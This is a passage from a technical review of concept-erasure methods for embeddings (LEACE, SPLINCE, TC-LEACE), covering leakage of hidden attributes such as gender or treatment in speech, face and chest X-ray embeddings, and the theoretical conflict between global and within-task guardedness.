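The paper gives two different baselines for verification on Common Voice. The table leaves out the two smallest weights because their gender scores on Common Voice are identical to earlier results for the unedited embeddings, which is probably a mistake.

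Verification got much worse, and with λ = 5 its AUROC on Sonos was not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. It is harder to tell how much gender information was removed from the Common Voice embeddings. About 80% of those speakers are men, so a probe that always guessed "male" would beat the 67.5% in the last row. But a probe trained to treat both genders equally could score 67.5% and still detect a good deal of gender information.

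The Sonos results are clearer, although the MLP probe scored exactly 53.4% on gender at every weight, with no variation between runs. It had probably learned to give the same answer every time. The adversaries had little effect on age and accent. On Common Voice, an MLP's accuracy on accent was about 41% at every weight, compared with 30% without an adversary.

Olijslager and colleagues also split the embedding into a demographic part and a remainder. They trained the remainder against adversaries and penalized covariance between the two parts. A probe's accuracy at predicting gender from the remainder fell to between 58% and 70%. But speaker verification from the remainder had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.63, so the split had also destroyed most of the speaker information.

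Some of this loss is unavoidable, because gender helps to tell speakers apart. If 80% of speakers are men, 32% of random pairs of different speakers are a man and a woman. But the adversarial training also changed the whole encoder to remove three attributes at once, whereas LEACE, which the study did not test, would remove a single direction for gender.

Earlier work suggested a much smaller loss. *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation* (2020) hid the speaker's sex in x-vectors, an older kind of speaker embedding, and made verification only slightly worse. A follow-up, *A bridge between features and evidence for binary attribute-driven perfect privacy* (2021), pointed out that the privacy test used a classifier trained on unprotected embeddings, so the test could not show that the information was gone.

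Öztürk and colleagues ran a stricter test in face recognition, training attackers on edited embeddings and testing them on other people. After LEACE, a linear attacker predicted gender with 48.0% balanced accuracy, but an MLP reached 96.0%, as high as before erasure. Their own eraser is also a linear map, but they train it against a nonlinear adversary and penalise changes in the similarity between images of the same person. With their eraser, face recognition matched 82.4% of same-person pairs at a low rate of false matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. None of the four types of attacker exceeded 52.5% on gender.

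### What the task label already reveals

He and colleagues studied the same conflict in November 2026 for tasks and attributes that are associated but not identical. Their experiments use images, not audio. Let Y be the label of the task that recipients are allowed to perform, and Z the attribute to hide, both with two classes. A recipient can learn about Z in two ways:

- Imputation uses the association between Y and Z. In their medical example, Y is a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and Z is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors use such tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis alone suggests whether a patient has one.
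- Conditional leakage is what the embedding adds, for example by distinguishing patients with a tube from those without one when all of them have a collapsed lung.

The strength of the association is β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0). Y alone predicts Z with an AUROC of (1 + |β|)/2. In the chest X-rays, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. β is therefore about 0.77, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

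An attack on the embeddings that scores above this figure proves conditional leakage, but a lower score does not rule it out. He and colleagues therefore also measure AUROC among images with the same task label, where imputation cannot help.

### Why global and within-task guardedness conflict

LEACE makes the embedding's overall covariance with Z zero. This covariance has three parts:

Cov(X, Z) = P(Y=0)·c₀ + P(Y=1)·c₁ + P(Y=0)·P(Y=1)·(ρ₁ − ρ₀)·(μ₁ − μ₀).

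Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the embedding and Z among inputs with task labels 0 and 1. For the same two groups, μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean embeddings, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of inputs that have the attribute. The last term comes from the association between task and attribute.

Suppose that after erasure the total is zero and the two task classes still have different means, so a linear classifier can still perform the task. If task and attribute are associated, the last part is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ must cancel it and cannot both be zero. A linear probe can then detect the attribute among examples that share a task label, for at least one of the two labels. Global and within-task linear guardedness therefore cannot both hold unless the linear task signal disappears. The earlier example with nurses is a case of this theorem.

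Erasing gender can distort a linear score for a disorder that is more common in one gender. Suppose 60% of a voice clinic's female patients and 20% of its male patients have a disorder, and the score averages 1 for people with the disorder and 0 for the rest. The average is then 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasing gender has to make these averages equal. If the score still separates ill from healthy people by 1 within each gender, men's scores have to rise by 0.4 relative to women's.

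The gap between women with the disorder and healthy men then shrinks from 1 to 0.6. If the scores in every group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for telling these two groups apart falls from 0.92 to 0.80. Telling men with the disorder from healthy women becomes easier, but if there are equal numbers of men and women, there are only a sixth as many of these pairs as of the first kind.

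Nonlinear erasers face a similar conflict. He et al. proved that if an embedding is fully independent of Z, and Y and Z are associated, any score computed from it that is informative about Y also reveals something about Z to a person who knows Y. Z can leak in this way even when Y and Z are not associated. If Y and Z are two independent coin flips and the embedding records only whether they match, the embedding alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work out Z exactly.

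### Faces and chest X-rays

For the face experiments, He and colleagues chose 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. One attribute in each pair was the task and the other was the concept to erase. After LEACE, linear probes were close to chance on new faces, but MLPs had a mean AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the image model.

LEACE hardly reduced conditional leakage. Among faces with the same task label, the attackers averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 and kept at least 91.5% of their original advantage over chance. Most of this leakage is nonlinear, but linear attackers did better where task and attribute were strongly associated. For the image model CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label averaged 0.579 over all task-attribute pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third.

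The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The table gives AUROC on new patients and includes TC-LEACE, a LEACE variant that He and colleagues designed for this problem.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
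| Same comparison, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, MLP probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still use the embeddings to distinguish treated from untreated patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A hospital might miss this if it compared only the overall scores, because the attack on the embedding alone scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis.

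Erasure mainly hurt linear classifiers. The linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell by 0.176, and 73% of that drop came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one. The MLP's score fell by only 0.021.

He and colleagues also tested a method that is essentially oracle LEACE. It made conditional leakage worse, in line with EleutherAI's warning about that eraser. With RAD-DINO, an MLP's AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

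### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with the task

Holstege and colleagues proposed SPLINCE, an eraser that protects a chosen task. Like LEACE, it looks for the smallest average edit, but it has to satisfy two constraints:

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy.

The first makes the concept linearly guarded. The second keeps the covariance between the embedding and the task label exactly as it was.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated components with variance 1. The concept covaries only with the second, and the task covaries equally with both. LEACE sets the second component to zero, which also removes its covariance with the task. SPLINCE replaces the second component with a copy of the first, so each component's covariance with the task is unchanged. But SPLINCE moves the embedding by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

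A newly trained linear classifier gains nothing from the copy, since the first component was already present. As in the earlier comparison of LEACE with SAL, the difference matters only if the classifier is regularised or the network is frozen. In the test on frozen Llama models, factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 13.4 after SPLINCE in Llama 3 8B, compared with 7.7 after LEACE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised this factor from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model behaves as before.

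Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found almost no difference between SPLINCE and LEACE on one image dataset and three text datasets. Their image task was to tell waterbirds from land birds while erasing the background, which usually matches the bird in the training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 56.5% before erasure to 13.7% after either method.

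When Pont and Garth first trained a transformation to reduce the overlap between task and concept, the same score was about 74% with both erasers. The choice of which directions to delete apparently matters much more here than the choice between LEACE and SPLINCE.

SPLINCE does not make the smallest possible edit, and it needs task labels for fitting. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers. It keeps both global guardedness and the linear task signal, so the theorem of He and colleagues implies that some linear conditional leakage must remain whenever task and concept are associated.

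The two constraints can also contradict each other. If the concept is speaker identity and the task is to predict a diagnosis that is fixed for each speaker, the direction SPLINCE must preserve is one of the directions it must delete, so SPLINCE has no solution.

### TC-LEACE: equal means within each task label

TC-LEACE, short for task-conditional LEACE, gives up global guardedness instead. It requires the mean embedding to be the same with and without the attribute among inputs that share a task label, so c₀ and c₁ become zero. To achieve this, He and colleagues apply the ordinary LEACE formula to two label columns, one for each value y of the task label:

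T_y = Z − ρ_y if the task label is y, and 0 otherwise.

Fitting the edit requires both labels for every input, but the edit itself is a single affine map that needs neither label for new inputs. It removes up to two directions. The remaining covariance with Z is the association term in the formula above, so a linear probe can still predict the attribute through its association with the task.

In the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the linear probe's loss, with about the same conditional leakage as LEACE. The score for the attack on the embedding alone rose from 0.804 to 0.857 because TC-LEACE is designed to leave imputation possible. An auditor who used only this score would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE.

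When tested within each diagnosis, the linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE, probably because of estimation error. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction precisely in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released, the linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnoses was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. An MLP still reached an AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

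The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between the concepts. In CelebA, among the third of pairs with the strongest association, it avoided about two thirds of the linear loss from comparisons across attribute groups. It did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest association, and its average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

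No published work has tested TC-LEACE on speech, but the idea could help the clinic that wants to hide identity and keep a diagnosis. An eraser could equalise the means of all speakers with the same diagnosis without making the two diagnostic groups' means equal. For 40 speakers, it would remove at most 38 directions instead of 39, normally leaving a linear difference between the groups. With so few speakers, that difference would also include chance differences in their voices and recording rooms, so the clinic would have to test its diagnostic classifier on new patients recorded elsewhere.
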